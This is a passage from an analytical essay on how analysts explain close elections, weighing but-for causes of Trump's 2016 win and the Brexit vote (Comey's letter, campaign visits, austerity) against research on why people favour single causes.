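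They first averaged five national tracking polls, which interview people continuously, over the last three weeks of the campaign. Clinton's average lead fell from six points to two, recovered to three and ended at two, which was also her lead in the actual vote. The slide appeared in the average on 24 or 25 October but probably began two days earlier, because each published figure includes interviews from previous days. Comey's letter came about halfway through the slide. The polls also differed. In one, her support collapsed in late October and then recovered, while in another it rose slightly over the same days.

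Kennedy and colleagues' second test used every national poll since 1 September and allowed for the trend over time and for differences in method. By this estimate, Clinton lost about two points immediately after the letter, but the loss faded before election day. They conclude that there is mixed evidence at best that the letter tipped the race.

Even so, a mixed result of this size means the claim could still be true. If Clinton's lead fell by two points, and the three northern states responded like the rest of the country, the letter was a but-for cause provided that about two-fifths of its effect remained on 8 November. Nobody measured how much remained. Gelman and Azari think her narrow loss may well be attributable to FBI leaks, which is consistent with these figures. But the polls cannot show what would have happened without the letter. Her lead was already shrinking, and it might have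 kept shrinking for other reasons. On 25 October, for example, news came that premiums under Obama's health law would rise by 25 per cent on average.

Many people made up their minds in the same period. The 13 per cent who decided in the final week, and who favoured Trump by nearly 30 points in Wisconsin, come from an exit poll. Kennedy and colleagues work out what would have happened if these voters had split evenly, and think that Clinton might have won Wisconsin and Florida but probably not Michigan or Pennsylvania. The answer depends on the starting point, however. The exit poll implies that Trump won Pennsylvania by about four points, when he really won by 0.7. Subtracting the late deciders' effect from the official margins gives Clinton all three northern states:

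| State | Decided in the last week (per cent of voters) | Trump's lead among them (points) | Even split, using the exit poll's own totals | Even split, using the official result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin | 14 | 29 | Clinton by 1.7 | Clinton by 3.3 |
| Michigan | 13 | 11 | Tie | Clinton by 1.2 |
| Pennsylvania | 15 | 17 | Trump by 1.7 | Clinton by 1.8 |

Neither method is clearly right. The exit poll was wrong about the overall level in Pennsylvania, and it may have been wrong about the late deciders too.

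There is some independent evidence of a late shift. The Pew Research Center interviewed 1,254 voters before the election and again after it. Eleven per cent, about the usual proportion, reported a different choice the second time, and they had voted for Trump by a margin of 16 points. In the four previous elections, the widest margin among such voters was 7 points. A 16-point lead among 11 per cent of voters amounts to about 1.8 points of national margin, though some of these people may have hidden their support for Trump in the first interview.

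"Late deciders" describes when the votes moved but not why. Kennedy and colleagues mention several possible reasons, including reluctant Republicans returning to their party and lukewarm Democrats staying at home, and say that the data cannot distinguish between them. Comey's letter is another possible reason. If it worked by persuading undecided voters, its two points overlap with the late deciders' votes, and adding them together counts the shared votes twice.

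Smaller factors could have decided one state. In Michigan, the number of votes fell by 2 per cent in the two counties where Obama had won more than 65 per cent in 2012, and rose by more than 8 per cent in counties where he had won less than 35. The two Democratic counties' share of the state's votes fell only slightly, from 21.0 per cent in 2012 to 20.2 per cent in 2016. But if each group of counties had leaned the way it did in 2012, these small changes would have helped Trump by about half a point, more than twice his margin in the state. The order of names on the ballot may also have decided Michigan, so the state's result had more but-for causes than Trump's presidency did.

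### Wisconsin, Pennsylvania and the missing visit

When Clinton blamed Comey for her defeat, critics pointed to her own campaign. David Axelrod, a former adviser to Obama, said, "Jim Comey didn't tell her not to campaign in Wisconsin after the convention." These critics assumed that Comey's actions and her absence from Wisconsin could not both have decided the election. The margin in Wisconsin was 0.8 points, so both could have, if campaign visits win votes.

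Devine (2018), in *What if Hillary Clinton Had Gone to Wisconsin?*, tested whether campaign visits win votes. He counted 515 public appearances by the four candidates for president and vice-president, including 157 by Trump and 101 by Clinton. He then compared counties in the eleven most visited states to see whether a party did better where its candidates had appeared than its 2012 vote, its advertising and the county's population would predict. Across the eleven states, no candidate's visits had a statistically reliable effect, not even Trump's, despite the size of his crowds.

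Devine also examined six important states one at a time and found two effects. Mike Pence, Trump's running mate, gained votes by visiting Ohio, and Clinton gained votes by visiting Pennsylvania. Each of her visits there was associated with a Democratic share 1.2 points higher and a Republican share 1.1 points lower in that county. There was weaker evidence of the same effect in Michigan.

These two findings need some caution. Devine tested four candidates in six states, leaving out Clinton in Wisconsin, which makes 23 combinations. Even if visits did nothing, about one of the 23 should have looked like a real effect, because the usual standard lets one test in twenty do so by luck. Devine found two, and he cannot explain why Clinton's visits would have worked in Pennsylvania but not in Florida, where she went more often.

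If visits to Wisconsin had worked as well as visits to Pennsylvania seem to have done, though, each would have moved the margin in the county visited by about 2.3 points. Clinton could then have won the state with a modest tour, making one visit to each of a set of counties that together held a third of its voters. But the evidence also allows that visits had no effect, as in most of Devine's tests, and in that case no number of visits would have been enough.

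Clinton's record in Pennsylvania is a better reason to doubt that she lost the election by staying away from Wisconsin. Devine points out in Good Authority's *Holding their convention in Wisconsin could help Democrats in 2020* (2019) that she visited Pennsylvania 18 times and still lost it. He may be right that her visits kept the state close, in which case they helped but were not enough. An explanation of her defeat has to cover both states, and her absence from Wisconsin cannot explain her loss in Pennsylvania. Her running mate, Tim Kaine, went to Wisconsin six times, more often than any other candidate, so the campaign had not abandoned the state. In a WPR interview, *Presidential candidate visits rarely gain votes*, Devine said he had extended the work to the elections from 2008 to 2020 and still did not find much evidence that visits move votes.

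### Austerity and the referendum

These American factors all had small effects, and they matter only because the margins were even smaller. The economist Thiemo Fetzer has claimed a much larger effect for one factor in the Brexit referendum, the British government's cuts to many working-age welfare benefits from 2010. In *Did Austerity Cause Brexit?* (2019), he compared areas and individuals according to how much they lost. He used the results of all British elections since 2000 and surveys that questioned the same people repeatedly, so he could compare people before and after a particular cut affected them.

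Support for UKIP rose more in the places that lost most from austerity. People affected by specific cuts also became more likely to say that officials did not care about them. Because UKIP voting was closely tied to Leave voting, Fetzer concluded that Remain could have won without austerity.

In *Debunking myths on links between austerity and Brexit* (2019), a reply to his critics, Fetzer estimates that about 35 points of Leave's 52 per cent came from people who had always wanted to leave, and the other 17 from people who had changed their minds. He attributes between 6 and 11 of those 17 points to austerity. An earlier summary, *Had austerity not happened*, put the effect at up to 10 points.

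Even the lowest of these figures, 6 points, is well above what austerity had to add to the Leave vote to be a but-for cause of the result. It had to add 1.9 points if the people it won over would otherwise have voted Remain, and 3.8 if they would otherwise have stayed at home. If Fetzer's low estimate were twice the true figure, the real effect would be 3 points, and austerity would be a but-for cause in the first case but not in the second.

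Some criticisms confuse the typical Leave voter with the voters who changed the result. For example, critics point out that pensioners voted heavily for Leave even though the government largely protected their incomes. Fetzer replies that older people had disliked the EU for years. Between 2000 and 2010, about 44 per cent of people over 60 said in a European survey that British membership was a bad thing, against 25 per cent of younger people. They would have voted Leave with or without the cuts. In the British Election Study, a large survey of voters, between 33 and 40 per cent of Leave's supporters in 2016 had changed their voting intention at least once since 2014. A but-for claim is about people like these, so describing the average Leave voter cannot refute it.

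The political scientist Rob Ford raised a different objection in 2019. He published a chart showing that UKIP did best in 2014 among people who thought the cuts had not gone far enough, the opposite of what Fetzer's theory seems to predict. Fetzer found in the same data that about half of UKIP's voters thought the cuts had gone too far. About 6 per cent wanted them to go much further, compared with 1.6 per cent of other voters, so Ford's pattern was real but came from a small minority of UKIP's supporters.

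Gelman's objection is harder to answer. In *Did Austerity Cause Brexit?* (2019), a blog post with the same title as Fetzer's paper, he calls Fetzer's arguments pretty convincing but gives two other explanations. The areas that suffered most from the cuts may already have been moving towards UKIP and would have continued to do so without them. Or the state of the national economy may have turned voters in those areas towards UKIP, with local cuts adding nothing. He does not see how Fetzer's data could distinguish between the three explanations. The surveys that follow individuals partly address the first point, because they compare people with their own past. They help less with the second, because people on low incomes may have reacted more strongly than others to the same national news. The paper's wording also became more cautious. An early abstract described exposure to austerity as "strongly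 and causally associated" with support for UKIP, while the published one refers to a significant association.

It is also unclear what Britain would have looked like without austerity. One reader of Fetzer's reply pointed out that the government was borrowing about 10 per cent of national income in 2010 and that all three main parties accepted that some cuts were needed. On this view the realistic alternative was milder austerity, which might have reduced the Leave vote by much less than 6 points. A claim that a result depended on one factor is incomplete without an account of what would have replaced that factor.

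Fetzer makes a second claim that does not depend on any of these vote shares. In the areas with the deepest cuts, many 2010 Liberal Democrat voters moved to UKIP in 2015. The Liberal Democrats lost most of their seats, and Cameron unexpectedly won a majority, so he had to hold the referendum he had promised. Without austerity, Fetzer argues, there might have been no referendum. This argument has more steps than the first, and any of them could be wrong, including the assumption that Cameron would otherwise have dropped the promise.

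Economists and political scientists have made similar claims about the American election. David Autor and three fellow economists calculated that Clinton would have won Michigan, Wisconsin, Pennsylvania and the presidency if imports from China had grown half as fast. In *Status threat, not economic hardship, explains the 2016 presidential vote* (2018), the political scientist Diana Mutz used surveys to argue that Trump's gains came from people who feared that their group was losing its position, not from people whose own finances had worsened. The sociologist Stephen Morgan reanalysed her data and concluded that material interests and status threat were too closely linked to rank, and Mutz defended her result in a reply. Morgan's objection is serious because the same survey answer, such as hostility to trade with China, can express either concern.

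Autor asks whether one change would have reversed the result, while Mutz compares how much different motives mattered. Both claims could be right, since imports might have lost Clinton the three states by making people anxious about their group's standing.

### Why the shares need not add up to 100 per cent

In her memoir, which Devine quotes, Clinton wrote that with such a narrow margin "everyone can have a pet theory about why I lost", and that it was difficult to rule anything out. She was right about the arithmetic, because two factors can both have been decisive even if they worked on the same voters.

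Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig found that places hurt most by Chinese imports voted more strongly for Leave. Fetzer regards their work as closely linked to his own. Imports closed factories, the people who lost their jobs claimed benefits, and after 2010 the government cut those benefits. Someone might have lost a factory job in this way, then lost part of their income to the cuts, and voted Leave only because both things had happened. Without the imports they would have kept the job, without the cuts they would have had the full benefit, and in either case they would have voted Remain. If there were 100,000 such people, a researcher studying trade could correctly attribute all 100,000 votes to imports, and one studying austerity could correctly attribute the same votes to the cuts, so the two shares of those votes would add up to 200 per cent.

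The estimate can also be zero for a factor that mattered to voters. Suppose another 100,000 people disliked both immigration and European law, and either dislike alone would have been enough to make them vote Leave. Removing one reason would have left the other, so neither was a but-for cause of any of these votes.

A reader who adds up published estimates and gets more than 100 per cent has therefore not caught anybody in a mistake.

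Whether one factor was a but-for cause can also depend on another factor. On 7 October 2016 a recording came out in which Trump talked about groping women, and it seemed to hurt him in the polls. Suppose it permanently cut his margin by one point and Comey's letter raised it by 1.5 points. Trump won Wisconsin by 0.8 points, so without the letter he would have lost the state. But if the recording had never come out, he would have won there by 1.8 points with the letter and by 0.3 points without it. Calling the letter decisive therefore assumes that the recording still came out.

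### Dividing the credit

Some methods divide credit so that the shares add up to 100 per cent. Suppose that a side would lose by 2.5 points without three factors, A, B and C. A is worth 2 points, B and C are worth 1 each, and their effects simply add. Together they are worth 4 points, so the side wins by 1.5. Without A it would lose by half a point, and without just B or just C it would still win by half a point. Only A is a but-for cause. But A alone would not have been enough, so giving it all the credit seems unfair.

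One solution, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for sharing the gains of cooperation, is to add the factors one at a time, in every possible order. In each order, the factor that turns defeat into victory gets the credit. If A comes first, its 2 points are not enough, and the next factor completes the win. So B gets the credit in the order A, B, C, and C gets it in the order A, C, B. In the other four orders, A completes the win. A therefore gets two-thirds of the credit, and B and C get one-sixth each.

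A simpler method is to divide the credit in proportion to the points, which gives A half and the other two a quarter each. That answers a different question, about the size of the vote and not about who won. It is closer to what Gelman and Azari have in mind when they treat explanations as additive, and for most purposes it is the better method, because it does not change when the starting point does. The first method does:

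| Deficit without the three factors (points) | Winning margin with them (points) | But-for causes | Credit for A | Credit for B and C, each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.5 | None | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1.5 | 2.5 | None | 2/3 | 1/6 |
| 2.5 | 1.5 | A | 2/3 | 1/6 |
| 3.5 | 0.5 | A, B and C | 1/3 | 1/3 |

The three factors move the same number of votes in every row, but A's share of the credit for the win rises from a third to two-thirds and then falls back to a third. The number of but-for causes goes from none to three. To know which row applies, an analyst would need to know how the vote would have gone without any of the factors, which nobody observes.

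The credit also depends on how the analyst lists the factors. Suppose A is immigration and the analyst splits it into two parts worth one point each, such as the number of migrants and the campaign's use of the subject. Any three of the four equal factors are now enough to win, so each gets a quarter of the credit. Immigration's total credit falls from two-thirds to a half, though nothing about the vote has changed. Averaging over all the orders also gives equal weight to sequences that could not have happened, such as a letter in October 2016 arriving before the financial crisis of 2008. The method is useful for showing that a factor can deserve credit without being a but-for cause, but the fractions mean little unless the effects, the starting point and the list of factors are all secure.

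### How many large effects there is room for

After a close vote, it is believable that the result would have been different without any one of many small factors, but not that many factors each had a large effect. *The piranha problem* (Tosh, Greengard and colleagues, 2021) collects several theorems that limit how many large effects on one outcome can exist together. The title compares large effects to piranhas, which eat one another when many share a tank.

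The simplest of these results concerns correlation, a measure from −1 to 1 of how closely two things go together. The square of a factor's correlation with an outcome is the proportion of the variation in that outcome that the factor accounts for. If the factors are unrelated, these proportions add up, and their total cannot exceed 100 per cent. So if p unrelated factors each have a correlation of at least τ with how people vote, then p × τ² ≤ 1, and p is at most 1/τ². The limit is four factors for a correlation of 0.5, eleven for 0.3 and a hundred for 0.1.

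Factors that are related to one another can be more numerous, but only if the relationship is strong enough. The general rule, for factors X₁ to Xₚ and an outcome y, is:

Σ |corr(Xᵢ, y)| ≤ √(p + Σ |corr(Xᵢ, Xⱼ)|), where the second sum counts every pair with i ≠ j in both directions.

Suppose researchers have published twenty factors, each with a correlation of 0.5 with the vote. The average correlation between the factors must then be at least 0.21, so many of them must partly measure the same thing, as conservative opinions and loyalty to the Republican Party do.

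Tosh and colleagues use voting as one of their main examples. Researchers have reported that voters respond to fear, hope, anger, hormones, droughts, shark attacks and the results of local college football games. If all these effects were large, they would interfere with one another. The effect of a football defeat would depend on whether there had been a recent shark attack, and nobody could measure a stable effect of either. Tosh and colleagues also imagine twenty independent causes, each strong enough to raise an evenly divided voter's chance of choosing a candidate from 50 to about 62 per cent. If all twenty pushed the same way, they could raise somebody's chance from 1 to 99 per cent, and nothing predicts individual votes that well.

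The effects may depend heavily on one another, most of them may be much smaller than researchers have reported, there may be only a few possible causes, or there may be a few large effects and many tiny ones. The last seems the most natural reading of 2016, since party loyalty accounted for most votes and many small factors each moved the vote by a point or less.

Tosh and colleagues warn that they cannot apply the theorems directly to data, and that the theorems do not cast doubt on any particular effect. The theorems restrict how many factors can account for much of the difference between one voter and another, but they hardly restrict how many can be large enough to decide a close vote. Suppose a factor reached a random half of the voters in Wisconsin and raised their chance of choosing Trump over Clinton from 50 to 50.8 per cent. That adds 0.4 points to his share and 0.8 to his lead,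 enough to decide the state. But the factor's correlation with the vote is only 0.008, and the theorem allows more than 15,000 unrelated factors of that size.

Fetzer's figures allow a rougher check of the same kind. He estimates that Leave gained 17 points from people who changed their minds, and he attributes 6 to 11 of those points to austerity. That leaves 6 to 11 points for immigration, the euro crisis, the campaign and everything else. Someone who credits austerity with 11 points and immigration with another 10 must assume either that the two groups of voters overlap or that other things were driving voters away from Leave at the same time. Both are possible, but a writer who claims two such effects should say which.

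### Which causes people pick

People use more than the but-for test when they name the cause of a result. Quillien and Barlev studied this in *Causal Judgment in the Wild* (2022), after Joe Biden won the presidential election of November 2020. They showed 207 Americans who had followed the election a map of the results. For each state Biden had carried, participants rated from 0 to 10 how far they agreed that he "won the presidency because he won" it.

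Under the but-for test, only California caused Biden's win, because he could have lost any other single state and still become president. Participants nevertheless gave higher ratings to Georgia, Arizona and Wisconsin than to California, although Wisconsin has fewer than a fifth as many electoral votes.

Quillien and Barlev think that people imagine the different ways an event could have gone and pick the factors that vary most closely with the outcome. To test this, they took tens of thousands of simulated elections from two published forecasts. In each simulation they redrew the result in one state at random, according to its probability, kept the other states as they were, and checked whether the presidency changed hands. They scaled the average effect by how uncertain the state's result was. California scores low because Biden won it in almost every simulation, whether or not he won the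 presidency. Georgia scores high because it has 16 electoral votes and one of the forecasts gave Biden only a 58 per cent chance there.

The scores matched people's average ratings well, with a correlation of 0.77 for both forecasts. A rival model did much worse, at 0.36. That model gives a factor more credit when fewer other things would have to change to make it decisive. If a committee passes a motion by seven votes to four, for example, each of the seven was one changed vote away from being decisive. The model does not account for how likely anything was.

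Trump's voters and Biden's voters ranked the states in almost the same order (correlation 0.97). Trump's voters gave lower ratings overall, probably because most of those in the sample thought that Biden had not won legitimately. Only 29 participants had voted for Trump, and 60 per cent of the sample were Democrats. The main weakness is that participants had just spent weeks hearing journalists talk about Georgia and Arizona, and may have been repeating what they had heard. Quillien and Barlev accept that they cannot rule this out.

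Texas was the only state whose loss alone would have changed the result in 2016. Without its 38 electoral votes, Trump would have had 268 and lost. Yet hardly anyone explains his victory by Texas, because few people can imagine the state voting for Clinton. If people treat other causes as they treat states, they will overlook steady ones, such as the party loyalty that gave Trump most of his votes, and pick ones that could easily have been different, such as the FBI director's letter about Clinton's emails or her decision not to visit Wisconsin during the general election campaign.

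## Testing the explanation one favours

Many of the proposed causes of the 2016 results were real, so showing that a factor mattered does not show that it mattered most. An analyst who has picked one cause should also ask why it seemed so convincing. In experiments, people favour a single cause before they have much evidence for it, then find more support for it, and keep believing in it even when the evidence turns out to be false. People's interests also make some causes more welcome than others, especially for campaigners and party officials.

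### Why people settle on one cause

Cummings complained that commentators expect a big event to have an equally big cause. Leman and Cinnirella tested a similar idea in a small experiment, reported in *A major event has a major cause* (2007). Each of 64 participants read one of four versions of a story about an attempt to assassinate an imaginary president, who died in some versions and survived in others, then rated how likely eight statements about the event were to be true. Participants were more willing to believe in a conspiracy when the president died, and this did not depend on how strongly they believed in real-world conspiracy theories. Schneier, in *Conspiracy Theories*, quotes Leman's name for the habit, "major event – major cause" reasoning.

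Inferring a strong cause from a large effect may sometimes be sensible. An organised plot probably kills its target more often than a lone gunman does, so a death is some evidence of a plot. Similarly, a landslide is some evidence of a strong cause. But the votes of 2016 had large consequences and small margins. The causes of the Leave vote had to produce a lead of 3.8 points. Politicians then turned that lead into Britain's departure from the EU, and they would probably have done the same with a lead half or twice the size. The importance of leaving therefore doesn't show how strong the causes of the vote were.

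Journalists also have a professional reason to prefer certain causes. The Wilson Quarterly's *Poll Perversity* summarises a 2005 article by Thomas Patterson, who studies the press at Harvard. According to Patterson, reporters explain the ups and downs of campaign polls by the candidates' strengths and flaws, and seldom by anything about the voters. He traces this to the old idea that news consists of events, which include a candidate's speech but not a voter's attitude. This is another reason why Comey's letter gets more attention than party loyalty. Patterson's account does not explain Marr, who chose a slow cause and dismissed the events.

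The psychologist Tania Lombrozo studied the preference for a single cause more directly in *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation* (2007). She asked students to imagine that they were doctors on another planet, treating an alien with two symptoms. One disease causes both symptoms, and two other diseases cause one each. When the students knew nothing about how common the diseases were, 96 per cent preferred the single disease to the pair. That is reasonable if all three diseases are about equally rare, because an alien is then less likely to catch two diseases than one.

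Lombrozo therefore gave 144 other students the number of aliens, out of 750, who had each disease, and varied the numbers so that the pair was sometimes much more likely. In a further experiment, 108 students learned how common the diseases were by watching a series of aliens test positive or negative on a screen. These are the percentages who still chose the single disease:

| Probability of the single disease compared with the pair | Students who read the numbers | Students who watched the screen |
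|---|---|---|
| 15 times as likely | 94 | 96 |
| Nine-tenths as likely | 89 | 59 |
| Half as likely | 67 | 56 |
| A tenth as likely | 39 | 41 |

Students who went by probability alone would have chosen the single disease in the first row and the pair in the other three. The students did respond to the numbers, but two in five still preferred the single disease when the pair was ten times as likely. Lombrozo's analysis of the written version suggests that they weighed the numbers about correctly but started out thinking the single disease four times as probable as the pair. A commentator with the same starting point would need evidence favouring two causes by more than four to one before preferring them to a single cause.

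Ignorance of arithmetic explains little of the preference for a single disease. In the written version, 69 per cent of the students could multiply two probabilities when a separate question asked them to, and about half justified their choice by saying that it was more probable. The preference nearly disappeared when Lombrozo did the calculation for them. In one case, 50 aliens had the single disease and about 73 had both of the others. When students had to work out the second figure, 61 per cent chose the single disease, compared with 17 per cent when Lombrozo stated it. Explaining an election is like the harder version, because nobody supplies the number of voters moved by each combination of causes.

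The alien experiments may exaggerate how much people want a single cause for an election result. *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations*, a study of 544 adults, found the preference for a single cause strongest when people chose between one cause and two to explain two separate effects, as in the alien's case. The preference was only modest when there was one effect to explain, which is closer to an election, and it reversed under a third arrangement. Columnists may therefore favour one cause as much because columns are short as because of how people reason.

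### When the simple explanation is the better one

Simple explanations can also be better at predicting. An explanation with many parts can fit the accidents of one case along with the general pattern, and it will then predict the next case badly. An account of 2016 that includes Comey's letter, the order of names on the Michigan ballot and the recording of Trump may fit that election perfectly but be useless for predicting the next one.

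Masket makes the political scientist's case for a few large causes. Between 1988 and 2016, no major-party candidate for president received less than 45 per cent of the two-party vote, so about 90 per cent of the vote was more or less settled before the campaign began. Much of the rest followed the fundamentals, which for Masket include war or peace as well as the economy. Bad weather, a faulty voting machine or a late news story could also matter. Campaigns had to compete for what remained, which Masket calls small but does not quantify.

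Forecasts based on such factors have often done well. CJR's *How to cover the presidential results* (2012), published the day after Obama's re-election, told reporters that the result had closely matched the forecasts, as in 2004 and 2008. A discussion of the 1988 campaign in *Party Competition and Media Messages* blames journalists for following daily movements in the polls while ignoring systematic forecasts. The CJR article also warned against tidy explanations. "The economy decided it" is itself a very tidy explanation, but forecasters had used the economy to predict the result before they used it to explain the result.

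A few large causes are also enough to explain a result when the margin is large. In 1984 Ronald Reagan beat the Democrat Walter Mondale by 18 points. Kathleen Frankovic of CBS News thought the campaign might not have mattered at all, and wrote in *The 1984 Election* that analysts should ask why anyone thought Reagan could lose, not what he did to win. No speech or advertisement was likely to shift the result by 18 points. In 2016, forecasts based on such causes pointed to a nearly even race, so the same few causes can explain why the election was close but not who won it.

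Thalia Vrantsidis and Lombrozo work out another condition in *Inside Ockham's Razor*, using the example of an old museum clock that runs slow and skips hours. One fault causes both problems, and two other faults cause one problem each. If each fault is independently present in 20 per cent of clocks, the chance that a clock has only the single fault is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 12.8 per cent. The chance that it has only the other two is 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 3.2 per cent, so the single fault is four times as likely. If each fault is present in 80 per cent of clocks, the figures are reversed and the pair is four times as likely.

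The odds reverse because "only this fault" also means "neither of the others", which is unlikely when all the faults are common. In three studies with 982 participants, people favoured the single fault more than the odds justified, even though the explanations stated which faults were absent. Apparently they paid too little attention to what each explanation ruled out. The error shrank when the missing faults were harder to ignore, for example because each would have had its own effect.

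Several possible causes of the Leave vote were common in 2016. Millions of people distrusted politicians, disliked the level of immigration, and resented paying for the financial crisis, and many felt all three. Anyone who claims that immigration alone explains the vote is therefore also claiming that distrust and resentment moved hardly anyone. A writer who has to state this second claim may want to soften the first. The comparison with a clock is only rough, because grievances, unlike faults, vary in strength.

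### How a chosen cause gathers support

After the students in Lombrozo's screen experiment had chosen an explanation, she asked them how common each disease was. The single disease affected about 7 per cent of the aliens. When the pair of diseases was twice as likely an explanation as the single one, students who had chosen the pair put that figure at 8 per cent on average, and those who had chosen the single disease put it at 19. When the pair was ten times as likely, the estimates were 10 and 29 per cent. The second gap alone could be chance, but both gaps together are convincing evidence of a difference. The two groups were about equally accurate on the other diseases.

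Lombrozo thinks that choosing an improbable single disease led some students to overestimate how often they had seen it. If they had first misjudged how common the disease was and chosen it for that reason, the same error should have appeared when the single disease was a likely explanation, and it did not. A reporter who has decided that lost factory jobs explain the vote in Pennsylvania may similarly overestimate how many of the people interviewed had lost one, and can check by counting them in the notes.

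Accepting one cause also makes people doubt the others. In the early 1970s the psychologist Harold Kelley called this discounting. People give a cause less weight when they can see another plausible one, and they are often right to do so. Suppose a lamp goes out, and either a dead bulb or a blown fuse would explain it. If each had an independent 20 per cent chance of happening, the chance that at least one happened was 36 per cent, so the chance that the bulb is dead is now 20 ÷ 36, or 56 per cent. If the owner then finds a blown fuse, that chance falls to 20 per cent.

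Finding another fault in a lamp that has gone out makes a dead bulb less likely but doesn't rule it out, because the lamp may have both faults. If the lamp had needed both faults to go out, finding one would have been no reason to doubt the other. In politics, people discount causes wrongly when they treat causes that add together as if only one could be present, as David Axelrod did with Comey's letter and Clinton's absence from Wisconsin.

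Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980), in *Perseverance of Social Theories*, tested whether people keep believing an explanation after its evidence is discredited. In their first experiment, with 70 Stanford students, most participants read about a successful firefighter and a failed one, including how each had answered questions with a risky and a cautious option. The successful firefighter took risks in the version half of them read, and avoided risks in the other. They then wrote a page explaining the connection between risk-taking and success. Two-thirds of them later learned that the experimenters had made up the connection, had shown other students the opposite, and did not know the truth. Their belief weakened only slightly, by an amount that could have been due to chance.

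The second experiment, with 60 students, separated the effect of reading the cases from the effect of explaining them. Afterwards, the students predicted how much more often good firefighters would choose the risky answer to new questions than bad firefighters would. Among students who had not been told that the cases were invented, those who had read about a successful risk-taker and those who had read the opposite gave predictions about 81 percentage points apart. The gap was 36 points among students who learned the truth without having written an explanation, and 68 points among those who learned it after writing one. So the correction removed more than half of the effect for students who had only read the cases, but only about a sixth for students who had explained them.

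Each group had ten students, so these figures are rough, and on one of the three measures the extra effect of explaining was not reliable by itself. Anderson and his colleagues also accept that it can be reasonable to keep a belief after the evidence for it has been discredited, because an invented case may make a reader think of a real mechanism, such as the nerve it takes to enter a burning building. But the two groups kept opposite beliefs, which could not both be right, and each found its own obvious. One student who had read about a successful risk-taker warned the experimenters that nobody would ever believe the opposite.

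Political commentators work under similar conditions, explaining results within hours from early figures that often change. An explanation based on those figures would probably persist after they were corrected. Publishing it may make it even harder to revise. Eyster, Li and Ridout's *A Theory of Ex Post Rationalization* (2022) presents a mathematical model of people who justify past mistakes, which predicts that they give new evidence less weight if they have already stated an estimate.

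### Who gains from an explanation

All this can happen to someone who does not care which cause is right, but parties and campaigns do care. Masket compares the Democrats after 2016 to Coca-Cola after New Coke, the recipe that failed in 1985. Managers who blamed the flavour would look for a better one, those who blamed the advertising would keep the flavour and change the advertisements, and those who could not agree might go back to the old recipe. In a party, someone who thinks Clinton lost because she was a woman has a reason to oppose nominating another woman, someone who thinks the party failed to excite minority voters has a reason to nominate a candidate who would excite them, and someone who blames bad luck has no reason to change anything.

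Masket spent four years following Democratic activists, officials and donors and interviewed 65 people, some of them regularly. According to the University of Denver's *A 2016 Election Postmortem*, about a third blamed identity politics. In their view, Clinton championed women, people of colour, gay and transgender people and the young without reaching out to working-class whites, who felt excluded and turned to Trump. Others blamed Clinton's weaknesses as a candidate, her sex, her advertisements or Trump's talent. Masket says the evidence does not support the identity politics explanation, but he mainly studied what Democrats believed and what they did about it.

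The Democrats began the 2020 contest with the largest and most diverse field of candidates in their history, and they chose Joe Biden. Journalists attributed his recovery from early defeats to luck. Masket thinks that many insiders had settled on him well before anyone voted, because they wanted above all to win and thought a moderate white man had the best chance. In Masket's account, the various explanations of 2016 together helped Biden win the nomination.

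The interviews show that Democrats' explanations for the 2016 loss went together with the choice of Biden, but they are weaker evidence about which came first. A Democrat who already wanted a moderate candidate would have found the explanation that blamed identity politics attractive, because it was a reason to nominate a moderate. It is also odd that such different explanations led to the same candidate, which suggests that the particular explanation mattered less than the fear of losing to Trump again. Masket can reply, also consistently with the interviews, that the disagreement itself was the cause, since a party that cannot agree on what went wrong falls back on the kind of candidate who has won before, as Coca-Cola fell back on its old recipe.

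Pacific Standard's *Explaining an Election, 1984 Edition* summarises the political scientist Marjorie Hershey's study of newspaper coverage of that year's election. She counted more than 80 explanations of Reagan's victory in coverage from the weeks after the vote, but only about ten two months later. The economy had grown by 7 per cent that year, but the newspapers concentrated on Reagan's humour and good looks, Mondale's promise to raise taxes, and the Democrats' supposed devotion to "special interests", which mostly meant racial minorities. The explanations that lasted were not the best supported, so agreement among commentators is weak evidence that they are right.

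Blaming special interests suited Democrats who wanted a more conservative party. One leading consultant complained soon after the election that "the white middle-class is rejecting us". Over the next few years, the party gave more weight to Super Tuesday, an early date when many states, mostly southern, voted on the nomination. This did not help the conservatives at first, since the governor of liberal Massachusetts won the nomination in 1988. But it helped Bill Clinton in 1992, when he promised to "end welfare as we know it" and criticised the influence of the civil rights leader Jesse Jackson. Pacific Standard attributes his nomination to a long effort to shape how the party's earlier defeats were explained.

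Over time, people do not always settle on fewer explanations or agree more. After Kamala Harris lost the 2024 presidential election to Trump, Masket (2025), in *It wasn't her fault (or was it?)*, surveyed 261 Democratic county chairs, who run the party locally. Starting a week after the vote, they ranked six explanations of her defeat. On average they put economic conditions first, followed by the candidates' personal traits (including race and sex), the unpopularity of Biden's administration, positions on the issues, campaign money and, last, the candidates' speeches. When 100 of the chairs answered again in July 2025, the average order was the same, but many individuals had changed their minds. Of the 43 who had put the economy first, only 23 still did. Some other chairs had come to blame the economy, but overall the most popular explanations had lost support and the less popular ones had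 gained it. The chairs agreed less than they had just after the election.

The 23 chairs who put the economy first both times are not many more than chance would produce. If the chairs' answers in July had been unrelated to their answers in November, at most about 18 of the 43 would have put the economy first again, because fewer than 43 of the 100 chose it in July. Some of the changes may mean little, because a chair who blames inflation and Biden's unpopularity almost equally can switch between them without really thinking differently. The 100 who replied twice may also not be typical of the 261. Still, the chairs had a strong interest in the question, and many of them did not have a settled answer.

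Masket regards his result as the opposite of the usual pattern, in which parties and journalists converge on one story, but he and Hershey measured different things. Hershey counted the explanations in newspapers, which print fewer articles about an election in January than in November, so the count could fall sharply even if nobody changed their mind. Masket offered the chairs the same six explanations both times, so his survey could show only how the chairs divided among them. The chairs also had no need to agree until they chose another candidate, and the Democrats never agreed on why they had lost in 2016.

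### Cummings and the £350 million

Cummings rejects a single big cause, but he thinks Leave would have lost without one message. Vote Leave said that EU membership cost Britain £350 million a week, and that the country should spend its money on priorities such as the National Health Service (NHS). This was the gross figure, and Cummings acknowledges that Britain got roughly half of it back. He says the campaign sometimes worded the claim to provoke an argument, which worked better than he had expected.

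These two positions are consistent. Calling the message necessary means that it was a but-for cause, and a close result can have many of those. Cummings thinks Leave would also have lost without immigration. In his summary, large forces made the contest competitive, Vote Leave exploited them, and Cameron and his chancellor, George Osborne, made big mistakes. If any one of the three had been different, he writes, Remain would very likely have won. His account therefore has three necessary causes rather than one, though his own campaign is among them.

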